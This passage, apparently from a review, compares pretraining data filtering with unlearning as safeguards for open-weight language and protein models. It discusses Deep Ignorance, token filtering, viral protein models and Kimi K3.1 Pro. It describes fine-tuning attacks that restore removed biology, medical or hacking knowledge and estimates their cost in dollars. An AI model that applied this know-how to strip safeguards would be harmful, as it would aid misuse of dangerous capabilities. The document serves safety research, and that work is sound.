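O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, as well as filtering its training data. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers into one subtly wrong version and one close to nonsense, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but it didn't help on their other tests and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text about biology attuned the models to the subject, and that the false statements were too disconnected to produce a coherent wrong belief. Better-designed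 false documents might do more, but here filtering alone worked at least as well.

### Filtering single tokens

A filter that removes only whole documents leaves fragments about the subject in the documents it keeps, and a model may learn from them. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents that happened to contain a few fragments of French. To keep a model ignorant of a subject, a developer may have to remove such fragments too.

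They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the nearest subject to keep. Models small enough to pretrain repeatedly are too weak to show any dangerous capability but can learn some medicine. They pretrained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

Labelling every token is harder than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" may be about medicine or computer security, depending on the sentence. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features. Language models described these features and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule lets the method label whole phrases such as "insert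 the catheter", not only their last word.

Running this over an entire pretraining corpus would take far too much compute, so they used it to label about 8 million tokens and used those to train a classifier that needs much less. The classifier is built on a small language model that reads text in both directions. They pretrained that model with half of its text from PubMed, and this worked better than using a larger general-purpose model.

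Developers can use the classifier's labels in two ways during pretraining. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, the developer also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal makes the surrounding text harder to follow but leaves the model less medical information to learn from.

Rathi and Radford first compared token filtering with document filtering in models of 521 million parameters, removing 3% to 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering removed less biology knowledge.

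They then asked how much pretraining the filter had in effect wasted. Suppose a filtered model trains with an amount of computation $C_f$ and ends with a loss of $L_f$ on medical text, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss of the unfiltered models falls with computation roughly as a power law,

$$L_b \propto C_b^{-\alpha},$$

so one can work out the $C_b$ at which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss $L_f$. The slowdown is

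$$\frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

Token removal slowed the 1.8-billion-parameter model's learning of medical text by a factor of more than 7,000. After its entire pretraining run, the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering slowed learning by a factor of about 30. The slowdown from both methods grew with model size.

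The exact figure of 7,000 is not very reliable because it comes from extending a fitted line beyond the models tested. The developers scaled the training data along with the model, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and the largest model in the series used about 900 times as much as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one smaller than any in the series. The figure also doesn't directly measure differences under fine-tuning, which were far smaller.

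The knowledge tests were consistent with the loss results. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance, while their scores on other sciences and the humanities hardly changed, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. Rathi and Radford also asked chat versions of the 1.8-billion-parameter models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. Token filtering made correct replies at least ten times less common, while document filtering had a much smaller effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the model pretrained with document filtering still answered that it came from contaminated food, although it got the details wrong. The model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

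Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model pretrained with token filtering refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests, although some researchers worry that a model needs to know a subject to refuse questions about it. The model pretrained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think this refusal training only requires a model to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. However, the token-filtered models were poor at telling one part of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably couldn't train them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

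### Undoing RMU and undoing the filters

Next, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on PubMed papers and counted the tokens each one needed to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For each model, they used the training settings that reached that level fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

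Before the attack, RMU had looked strongest, with a loss on medical text about three times as high as that of the model with token removal. Most of this advantage disappeared in the first couple of fine-tuning steps, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually. As models got larger, the attack needed fewer tokens relative to the pretraining run for every method, but this ratio fell fastest for RMU. If the trend continues, RMU will do even worse on bigger models.

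In one study, document filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as unlearning did, and in the other, 1.5 times as much. A third comparison, by Glarou and Jaggi, seems to point the other way, since the unlearning method RMU took more fine-tuning to undo than document filtering did. The set-ups differ in almost every respect.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
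|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion | 1.03 billion |
| Subject removed | Proxy knowledge for biological weapons | Medicine | Medicine |
| Unlearning method | Circuit breaking | RMU | RMU |
| Starting model for unlearning | Unfiltered | Apparently unfiltered | Already filtered |
| Recovery means matching the unfiltered model's | WMDP-Bio score | Loss on PubMed text | Loss on PubMed text |
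| Fine-tuning needed to undo document filtering, relative to unlearning | More than 10 times | 1.5 times | About 0.7 times |

The starting model explains the odd result in the last column. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that they had pretrained on filtered documents, and undoing the combination took 1.34 to 1.47 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone, depending on model size. That ratio measures the modest benefit of adding unlearning to filtering. Rathi and Radford appear to have applied RMU to their unfiltered models. The direction of their result fits this, because RMU on top of a filter should have taken more tokens to undo than the filter alone. O'Brien and colleagues also ran circuit breaking on the unfiltered model, so the starting model can't account for the difference between 1.5 and more than 10.

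The choice of unlearning method cannot explain the larger gap either. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking because an earlier benchmark had found it the hardest method to undo, so their gap should, if anything, have been smaller than one measured against RMU.

A more likely reason is that the filters left their models ignorant to different degrees. Dangerous biology is a narrow subject with a distinctive vocabulary, and the search by O'Brien and colleagues caught nearly all of it in tests. Medicine is more widespread. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of their documents contained no medical tokens, and that 37% were more than a tenth medical. Their document filter removed 18%, so at least 19% of the original documents stayed in even though more than a tenth of their tokens were medical, and a model trained on them isn't ignorant of medicine. Token removal got rid of most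 of this remaining medical text, and its 13-fold advantage over RMU is close to what O'Brien and colleagues report. If this is right, the choice between filtering documents and filtering tokens matters less than how much of the subject gets past the filter.

The measure of recovery probably matters as well. The unfiltered model never specialised in PubMed papers, so a filtered model can catch up with it partly by learning how such papers are written. At 1.03 billion parameters, Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss after 0.10 million tokens of PubMed text, which is roughly the length of a novel and too little to learn medicine from. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues read about 3,000 times as much text on their subject and still hadn't caught up on the exam. Answering a question about a particular virus requires a specific fact, which a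 model doesn't get from learning the style of virology papers.

The trend that Rathi and Radford found suggests that the gap should widen further with model size, but O'Brien and colleagues trained at only one size, so their results can't show whether it does. The advantage of token filtering over document filtering also varies between studies. Glarou and Jaggi found that token filtering took 2.2 times as many tokens to undo at 1.03 billion parameters, while Rathi and Radford's ratios imply nearly 9 times as many at 1.8 billion. I would treat any single multiple as specific to its experiment. In both experiments where researchers unlearned an ordinary, unfiltered model, filtering was harder to undo than unlearning.

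### Limits of the evidence

Filters depend on labels, which contain errors. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of these errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random before pretraining. When the labels were otherwise good, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Their best classifier disagreed with about 11% of the labels it was meant to reproduce, and those labels were also imperfect.

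A developer can compensate for a weak classifier by removing anything remotely suspicious. Large models can still learn neighbouring subjects from the remaining text, but models of every size lose some general ability. The developer also has to choose what the classifier looks for. Rathi and Radford trained theirs to find text *about* medicine, although they wanted to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. Some passages may help without mentioning medicine, and this kind of classifier would miss them.

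It is also unclear who would label the data for the most capable models. Every labeller in these experiments was far more capable than the models whose training data it helped filter, but a company pretraining its best model has no stronger model to use. Rathi and Radford found one encouraging sign. A token classifier trained on a weaker classifier's labels outperformed that classifier, though document classifiers in the same test did worse than the classifiers that labelled their data.

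Both studies measured stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, not the capabilities themselves. O'Brien and colleagues took the benchmark as their target and didn't try to settle where to draw the line on acceptable biology knowledge. Their models handled only text and were weaker than other open models of their size. They also note that different attacks would probably recover more than theirs did.

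It isn't certain that filtering will keep getting better with scale, either. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter, which would reverse the trend at some size they haven't reached. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence from a different kind of model. Removing viral proteins from the training data increasingly hurt predictions about viruses as training went on, at both 650 million and 3 billion parameters, though there was only one training run per model.

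Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another team, one pretrained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the other, and prompts with examples of harmful replies succeeded on it more often. Circuit breaking was effective on these models. The researchers guess that filtering can block knowledge, which consists of precise facts from a small share of the documents, but not a tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with bad requests, because a model needs no special facts for that.

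O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that the protection is permanent, even for knowledge. They call their models "tamper-resistant" rather than "tamper-robust" because they don't expect filtering to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good data. They concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, so the protection depends mostly on how hard it is for an attacker to get the right text.

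## The view that neither lasts and the difference is price

If a filtered model is safe only for as long as an attacker lacks the missing text, then filtering also only delays the attacker. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard on an open-weight model, so developers can only try to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Several of them, including Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper, also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so some of the researchers with the best evidence for filtering accept this view's premise.

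If neither method lasts, unlearning has a lower standard to meet. The classical definition treats a model that never saw the data as the ideal. But if an attacker can teach that model the subject for a modest sum, unlearning only needs to be about as expensive to reverse. A developer with a finished model would then need to know how much more an attacker would have to spend if the model were pretrained again on filtered data.

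### The Deep Ignorance attack in dollars

The main attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which sounds like a lot. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* converts it into money. O'Brien and colleagues needed roughly 17 hours on two H200s, a type of Nvidia data-centre GPU, for their four fine-tuning runs:

$$\frac{17 \text{ hours} \times 2 \text{ GPUs}}{4 \text{ runs}} = 8.5 \text{ GPU-hours per run}$$

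Updating every weight presumably takes longer than training a small set of added weights, so the paper estimates that a full run takes close to 10 GPU-hours. At $5 per GPU-hour, that costs $50, or about 16 cents per million tokens.

The same paper calls $50 the price of reversing the safeguard, which is a little too strong. The attack ended before the filtered models had caught up, so the money bought only a partial recovery.

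Unlearning is cheaper to undo than filtering. Circuit breaking was undone in less than a tenth of the steps, which at the same rate comes to under $5. Filtering did far better in relative terms, but someone willing to spend $5 to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens would very likely spend $50.

Pretraining each model took about five days on 128 GPUs, or some 15,000 GPU-hours. Ignoring differences between types of GPU, the developer used about 1,500 GPU-hours for every one the attacker used.

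### Viral proteins

In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), the University of Oxford and other organisations published an attack that fully succeeded against a protein language model, which processes chains of amino acids instead of words. During pretraining, this kind of model learns to fill in hidden amino acids. Biologists use the trained model to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

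Filtering is the usual safeguard for biological models with open weights. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson also describe filtering as the measure developers rely on to prevent misuse of such models.

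The researchers pretrained protein models of 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, using the existing ESM-2 design. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens from a database of some 50 million proteins. To vary how much the filter removed, they defined six tiers, each containing the next.

| Tier | Proteins it covers | Sequences removed | Share of the database |
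|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| 4 | Viruses on official biosecurity control lists | Testing only | |
| 5 | Influenza A | Testing only | |

They trained filtered models for tiers 0 to 3 only, and at 3 billion parameters only for tiers 0 and 1.

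The filters made the models worse on viral proteins and barely affected them on other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the loss on viral proteins rose by 0.10 with the narrowest filter and 0.16 with the widest, while the loss on other proteins never changed by more than 0.008 at any model size. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. The effect also grew with model size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the tier-1 model. On other proteins the two improved equally.

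The loss was uneven across viral families. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the damage to amino-acid prediction among the larger viral families. The unfiltered models had predicted these viruses best. For the influenza family, the filtered model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as the unfiltered model, apparently because the unfiltered model had learned little about that family that filtering could remove.

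Next, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had held back. A model counted as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Models of every size recovered within 1.31 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the number used in pretraining.

They converted the computation into dollars. At 3 billion parameters, recovery took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). An H100, another Nvidia GPU, can do about $989 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second, and they assumed that the training used 34% of that:

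$$\frac{24 \times 10^{18}}{0.34 \times 989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 71{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 20 \text{ hours}$$

At $4 per hour, this comes to $79, or $47 at the lower end of the range. At the same rate, recovery cost about $14 to $15 for the model with 650 million parameters and $1 to $1.50 for the one with 150 million.

These prices are for the group that was slowest to recover, a mixture of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. The more worrying proteins recovered sooner. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovering the proteins of viruses on the control lists cost $4 to $6. Those of other human viruses and influenza A had recovered by the researchers' first check, at a cost of no more than about $2.

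The compute needed for recovery clearly rises with model size, and the reason matters for anyone hoping that filtering will protect much larger models. The researchers conclude that bigger models need more tokens to recover because filtering leaves them further behind. This holds between the smaller sizes but is less certain between the two largest. The 3-billion-parameter model does 4.1 times as much computation per token as the 650-million-parameter model, and after adjusting for that, it needed between 0.7 and 1.4 times as many tokens. Most of the extra compute may therefore come from running a bigger model.

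In one experiment, harmless fine-tuning did help a filtered model. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter had not excluded. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. The filtered model presumably gained general skill at predicting the effects of mutations, and little that was specific to viruses.

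The experiment shows that the effect of a very clean filter, applied to a subject whose boundary is unusually easy to draw, could be undone on a budget a student could afford. It doesn't show that filtering is no better than unlearning, because the researchers didn't test unlearning. They also measured how well models predict viral proteins, which is some distance from the ability to cause harm.

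### Whether the delay belongs to the filter

Comparing safeguards by how many fine-tuning steps it takes to undo them assumes that the number of steps measures something about the safeguard. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, arguing that the same model can be quick or slow to retrain depending on how its weights are represented.

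A toy model with two weights shows how. Suppose it computes $f(x) = abx$. The weights $a = 1, b = 1$ and the weights $a = 10, b = 0.1$ give the same answer to every input, since only the product matters. Fine-tuning adjusts $a$ and $b$ separately, though, and one small step of plain gradient descent changes the product by approximately

$$\Delta(ab) \approx -\eta\,(a^2 + b^2)\,g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the setting that fixes how large each step is) and $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. The bracket equals 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second. The second version learns roughly 50 times faster at the same learning rate, although no test of its answers could tell the two apart. Large language models contain many pairs of weights with this property.

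Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that measuring how much information about a subject remains in a model can't by itself guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly. In their simplest example, a model computes $aX$, where $X$ is either $1$ or $-1$, and the correct answer is $X$. With $a = 0$, the model always outputs zero, so its output contains no information about the answer. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, and a single step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 takes $a$ from 0 to 1, solving the task. The model can learn this quickly because its input already has the right form. A filtered language model that retains knowledge of ordinary biology may be in a somewhat similar position.

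They then tested two of the original Deep Ignorance models, the strongly filtered one and the unfiltered one. They fine-tuned each on 1,173 of the WMDP-Bio questions and kept 100 for testing, with three runs per condition. They tested the released versions as well as a filtered model rewritten to learn faster and an unfiltered model rewritten to learn more slowly. The rewriting takes no training or data and doesn't change the models' answers.

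| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on the 100 held-out questions (%) | Median steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn fast | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

Rewriting erased the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured is "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model.

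The experiment is too small to show whether the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Each run lasted 293 steps, about a thirty-fourth as many as the original attack. On the 100 held-out questions, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model scored 60%. Rewriting closed about three-fifths of the original gap, but the remaining gap is only six questions, and the sampling error on each score is about five points.

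The choice of training material is a bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the papers behind the benchmark, which contain the missing facts. Rosati and colleagues trained theirs on exam questions, and one WMDP question seldom contains the answer to another. Progress on the held-out questions must then come mostly from knowledge the model already had or from exam technique, since many of the questions are easy to guess. The filtered model's rise from 45% to 54% could be mostly exam technique. Repeating the test on the 868 questions that are harder to guess, with the papers as training material and a much longer run, would give stronger evidence.

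Their rewriting is also similar to choosing a better learning rate. In one of their own experiments on a small model, the two were exactly equivalent, and a higher learning rate cancelled the effect of the rewriting. For the Deep Ignorance models, they used plain gradient descent with a single learning rate, whereas most fine-tuning of language models uses optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. The formula above would need further work to apply to those optimisers. This criticism applies less to Rathi and Radford, who used the fastest settings they found for each model when they compared filters with RMU, though a search over learning rates doesn't cover every way of rewriting a model.

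An attacker can rewrite a model's weights with almost no effort, so a developer should report how much effort the easiest attack takes, including attacks that start with such a rewrite. The same applies to unlearned models. Rosati and colleagues also scrubbed two news categories from a very small language model, and rewriting the scrubbed model's weights cut the steps needed for recovery from 280 to 25, in a single run. In their discussion, they retreat from the stronger claim and describe their result as a limit on guarantees, not on the usefulness of filtering or unlearning.

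### Filtering in released models

Two developers have published results for open-weight models much larger than those in the experiments above. Both compared what the model could do for a determined attacker with what was already available, an approach that fits this view.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight language model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, a process that *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on tasks related to creating threats, and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions in an environment where it could write and run code. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk threshold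 in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what was possible in biology. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

Casper and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They suspect that success depends on implementation details, and complain that comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much computing they used to do it. The web browsing may also matter, because filtering withholds facts during training, and a model that has learned to look things up depends less on facts stored in its weights.

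This kind of test doesn't measure how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard. If a safeguard only delays an attacker, the developer should decide about release as if the safeguard were already gone. But the result depends on what competing models can do at the time. A model that adds no danger in August 2025 passes partly because other models are already as capable.

The more recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability".

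Moonshot AI filtered only the data it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro after pretraining. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", its predecessor, so there was no new pretraining run to filter. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as it trained further. It traced this to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a developer continues training on selected data. Moonshot removed both, but whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in its own pretraining stayed in the weights.

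Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that it had trained without the removal, on an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5 |
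| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7 |

Further training added 57 points to the predecessor's score, and the removal lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. The released model fails twice as often as the unrestricted version but can still do most of what Moonshot was trying to hold back. Finding and exploiting flaws seems to depend heavily on general programming ability, which the company deliberately kept. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the cases where filtering may struggle, because attack and defence use much the same skills.

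This doesn't count against pretraining filters in general, since the model had already seen the material before the filter was applied. The case is closer to that of a developer who discovers a problem in a finished model and wants to avoid making it worse. Leaving data out of later training can only slow an ability's growth, whereas unlearning tries to remove the ability. The comparison also covers only the model as released, so it doesn't measure how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points.

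### Why the budgets can't be ranked

It is tempting to put all the attacks on filtered models in one list and sort them by cost.

| Filtered model | Attack budget | Computing cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance, 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | About $50 | Still below the unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio |
| The same model, rewritten to learn fast | 293 steps, 1,172 questions | No dollar figure | Six points below the unfiltered model on 100 held-out questions |
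| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | $47 to $79 | Matched the unfiltered model on viral proteins |
| Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model, 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | Under 1 cent | Matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text |

The last price is based on the Deep Ignorance rate of 16 cents per million tokens, reduced for the smaller model. In the table, undoing one filter costs more than 5,000 times as much as undoing another, but most of that difference comes from the measurements.

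Ten thousand steps in one paper can be less training than one thousand in another, because researchers choose how much text to process in each step. A step averaged about 30,000 tokens in the Deep Ignorance attack and 262,144 in the protein attack, while Rosati and colleagues used four exam questions per step.

Tokens are a better unit, but a token is a word or piece of a word in one experiment and a single amino acid in another. Each token also takes more compute to process in a larger model. Converting to dollars corrects for that, but it requires assuming GPU prices ($5 an hour for one type, $4 for another) and guessing how efficiently the attacker uses the GPUs. An attacker with a poor set-up could easily pay twice the estimate.

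The biggest difficulty in comparing the attack budgets is that they have different endpoints. Each attacker tries to match an unfiltered model of the same size, but matching a small model's loss on PubMed text is much easier than learning the facts for an exam. Some budgets were also measured when the attack succeeded, and others when the researchers stopped.

This also explains why two findings about model size seem to contradict each other. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller fraction of their pretraining tokens to recover, while the protein researchers found that they needed a larger one. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the fraction could fall even if the attack itself took more tokens. In the protein study, every model was pretrained on the same amount of data. Because of this difference, neither trend is much evidence about the other.

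Comparisons within one experiment avoid most of this if the same researchers attack both safeguards with the same data and the same threshold for success. The ratios of attack effort between filtering and unlearning, from about 1.5 to more than 10, are therefore better evidence than any absolute measure of that effort. But they still depend on how hard the researchers searched for a fast attack on each model.

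### What the bill leaves out

An attacker needs a suitable dataset as well as a rented GPU. The $50 estimate assumes that the dataset is ready to use, as its source acknowledges. Deep Ignorance had one because the makers of the WMDP benchmark had already assembled the papers. Someone without that collection would have to know which papers matter, then obtain and clean them, which takes some of the expertise that the attacker hopes to get from the model. Protein sequences are easier to collect because most are in public databases.

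If data is the main obstacle to fine-tuning, governments and database owners can make it harder to get without touching any model. The protein researchers find their results encouraging for this approach. In their 650-million-parameter model, filtering out some viral families had little effect on predictions about the families that stayed in, which suggests that a model needs data on a particular family to become good at it. If so, restricting access to sequences from the most dangerous viruses would make fine-tuning harder for everyone. But the restrictions would have to come before the sequences spread, and many are already public.

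Lack of skill is also a barrier. Fine-tuning a model with a few billion parameters is routine for an engineer, but many people who might want to misuse one have never done it. This barrier is probably falling, since the models that governments worry about are also good at writing and running code.

The estimates also leave out failed attempts. A published price usually covers the run that worked, with settings chosen by experienced researchers who knew what result they were aiming for. An attacker may need several tries and has to judge whether the model's new answers are correct, which a benchmark score can only partly show.

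Other omitted factors could lower the price. Fine-tuning all the weights may not be the cheapest method, and the protein researchers mention that editing weights directly or putting the missing material in the prompt could cost less. The price also falls after release, because GPUs get cheaper and fine-tuning methods improve while the safeguards in the published weights stay the same.

An attacker can avoid the work of undoing a filter by downloading an unfiltered model instead. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open model scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so someone who wanted an open model for hacking had no reason to restore that ability in Moonshot's. The same is true of the Deep Ignorance models, which have less knowledge of biology than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The effort needed to undo a filter matters only when the filtered model is better than every unfiltered one the attacker can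 get.

### The case for a higher price

Defenders of filtering can accept nearly all of this and still prefer filtering. Security measures seldom stop everybody, and a safeguard that takes a day, some skill and a good dataset to remove will stop more people than one that takes a few minutes. Casper and colleagues ask only for this when they propose making harmful fine-tuning onerous. How much the added difficulty helps depends on who the attackers are. Spending $50 or $5,000 would hardly matter to a state programme, but someone acting alone, on impulse or without training, might give up long before running out of money.

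Price could matter more for larger models. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the cost of restoring the protein models grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that trend continued up to the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, restoration would cost something like $45,000 to $75,000. This is only a rough estimate, because it extends the trend by a factor of almost a thousand and applies it to a different kind of model. Kimi K3 also uses only part of its weights for each token, which would lower the figure. Even so, the attacker would need a cluster and people who can run it, and far fewer people could arrange that than could spend $79.

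The other reply is that the two safeguards differ in more than how much they cost to remove. Harmless fine-tuning undid circuit breaking but not filtering, so an unlearned model can lose its safeguard without anyone trying to remove it. A developer of open weights who worries mainly about careless customers therefore has a stronger reason to filter than one who worries mainly about well-funded attackers.

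The view that only the price differs is strongest against the claim that filtering makes a model permanently safe, which few people who study filtering would make. It is weaker as a defence of unlearning. Even if filtering can be undone for $50, a safeguard that can be undone for $5 isn't necessarily adequate, and one added after training that can be undone by accident still has to be rebuilt or replaced. The view does make the goal more modest, because a safeguard added after training would be a fair substitute for filtering if it took as much deliberate work to remove, even if neither lasted.

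## Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

A model that has lost its knowledge of a subject can get the same WMDP score as one that has merely stopped answering questions about it. An attacker who trains the first model further has to teach it the subject from documents, as with a filtered model, but the second only has to start answering again, which may take very little data and perhaps none on the subject. If unlearning only hides knowledge, it will be difficult to make it as hard to undo as filtering.

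Most relearning attacks can't show whether unlearning removed knowledge or hid it. Suppose someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on biology papers and its WMDP-Bio score rises. The papers may have uncovered knowledge still in the model, or they may have taught it the answers. A fast rise suggests the knowledge was hidden, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need for comparison. Some safeguards also work by slowing down fine-tuning, which would make hidden knowledge look like missing knowledge.

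### Testing on facts the attacker never had

One way to check whether unlearning removed knowledge is to train the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on others. The developer lists facts that the model knows and should lose, chosen so that none of them helps anyone guess another. The developer randomly splits them into an attack set, $T$, which gets most of the facts, and a test set, $V$, then unlearns both. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$ and tests it on $V$. Because $T$ contains nothing about $V$, correct answers beyond what guessing would produce must come from the weights. The attack can work because the same procedure suppressed both sets, so training that reverses it for $T$ may reverse it for $V$ too.

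The test set matters. For example, suppose a model has learned the construction dates of 1,000 lighthouses. Researchers use 800 of the dates for the attack and keep the other 200 for the test. Each question offers four dates, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Test dates before the attack (%) | Attack dates after the attack (%) | Test dates after the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 99 | 91 |
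| Unlearned, dates hidden | 27 | 98 | 84 |
| Unlearned, dates removed | 27 | 98 | 26 |
| Never taught the dates | 25 | 98 | 25 |

Before the attack, the two unlearned models look the same. Their scores on the 800 attack dates don't distinguish them either, because any model can memorise those dates, even one with no earlier training on the lighthouses. Only the last column, which covers the 200 dates left out of the attack, shows the difference. The model with hidden dates recovers those 200, while the other learns only the 800 used in the attack.

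Deeb and Roger summarise such results as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the attack}}$$

The recovery rate is $84/91$, or 92%, for the model with hidden dates. It is still $26/91$, or 29%, for the model that lost its dates, because some guesses are correct. A rate of about 30% on a four-option exam therefore means no knowledge was recovered.

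They also give a formal definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If history had gone the other way, the weights after unlearning should not be different in any predictable way. This definition doesn't require a second model pretrained without the data, as the classical one does, but it only makes sense for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

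A high score on $V$ is evidence that the information is still there, but a low score is weaker evidence that it was removed, because a better attack might have found the information.

### What Deeb and Roger recovered

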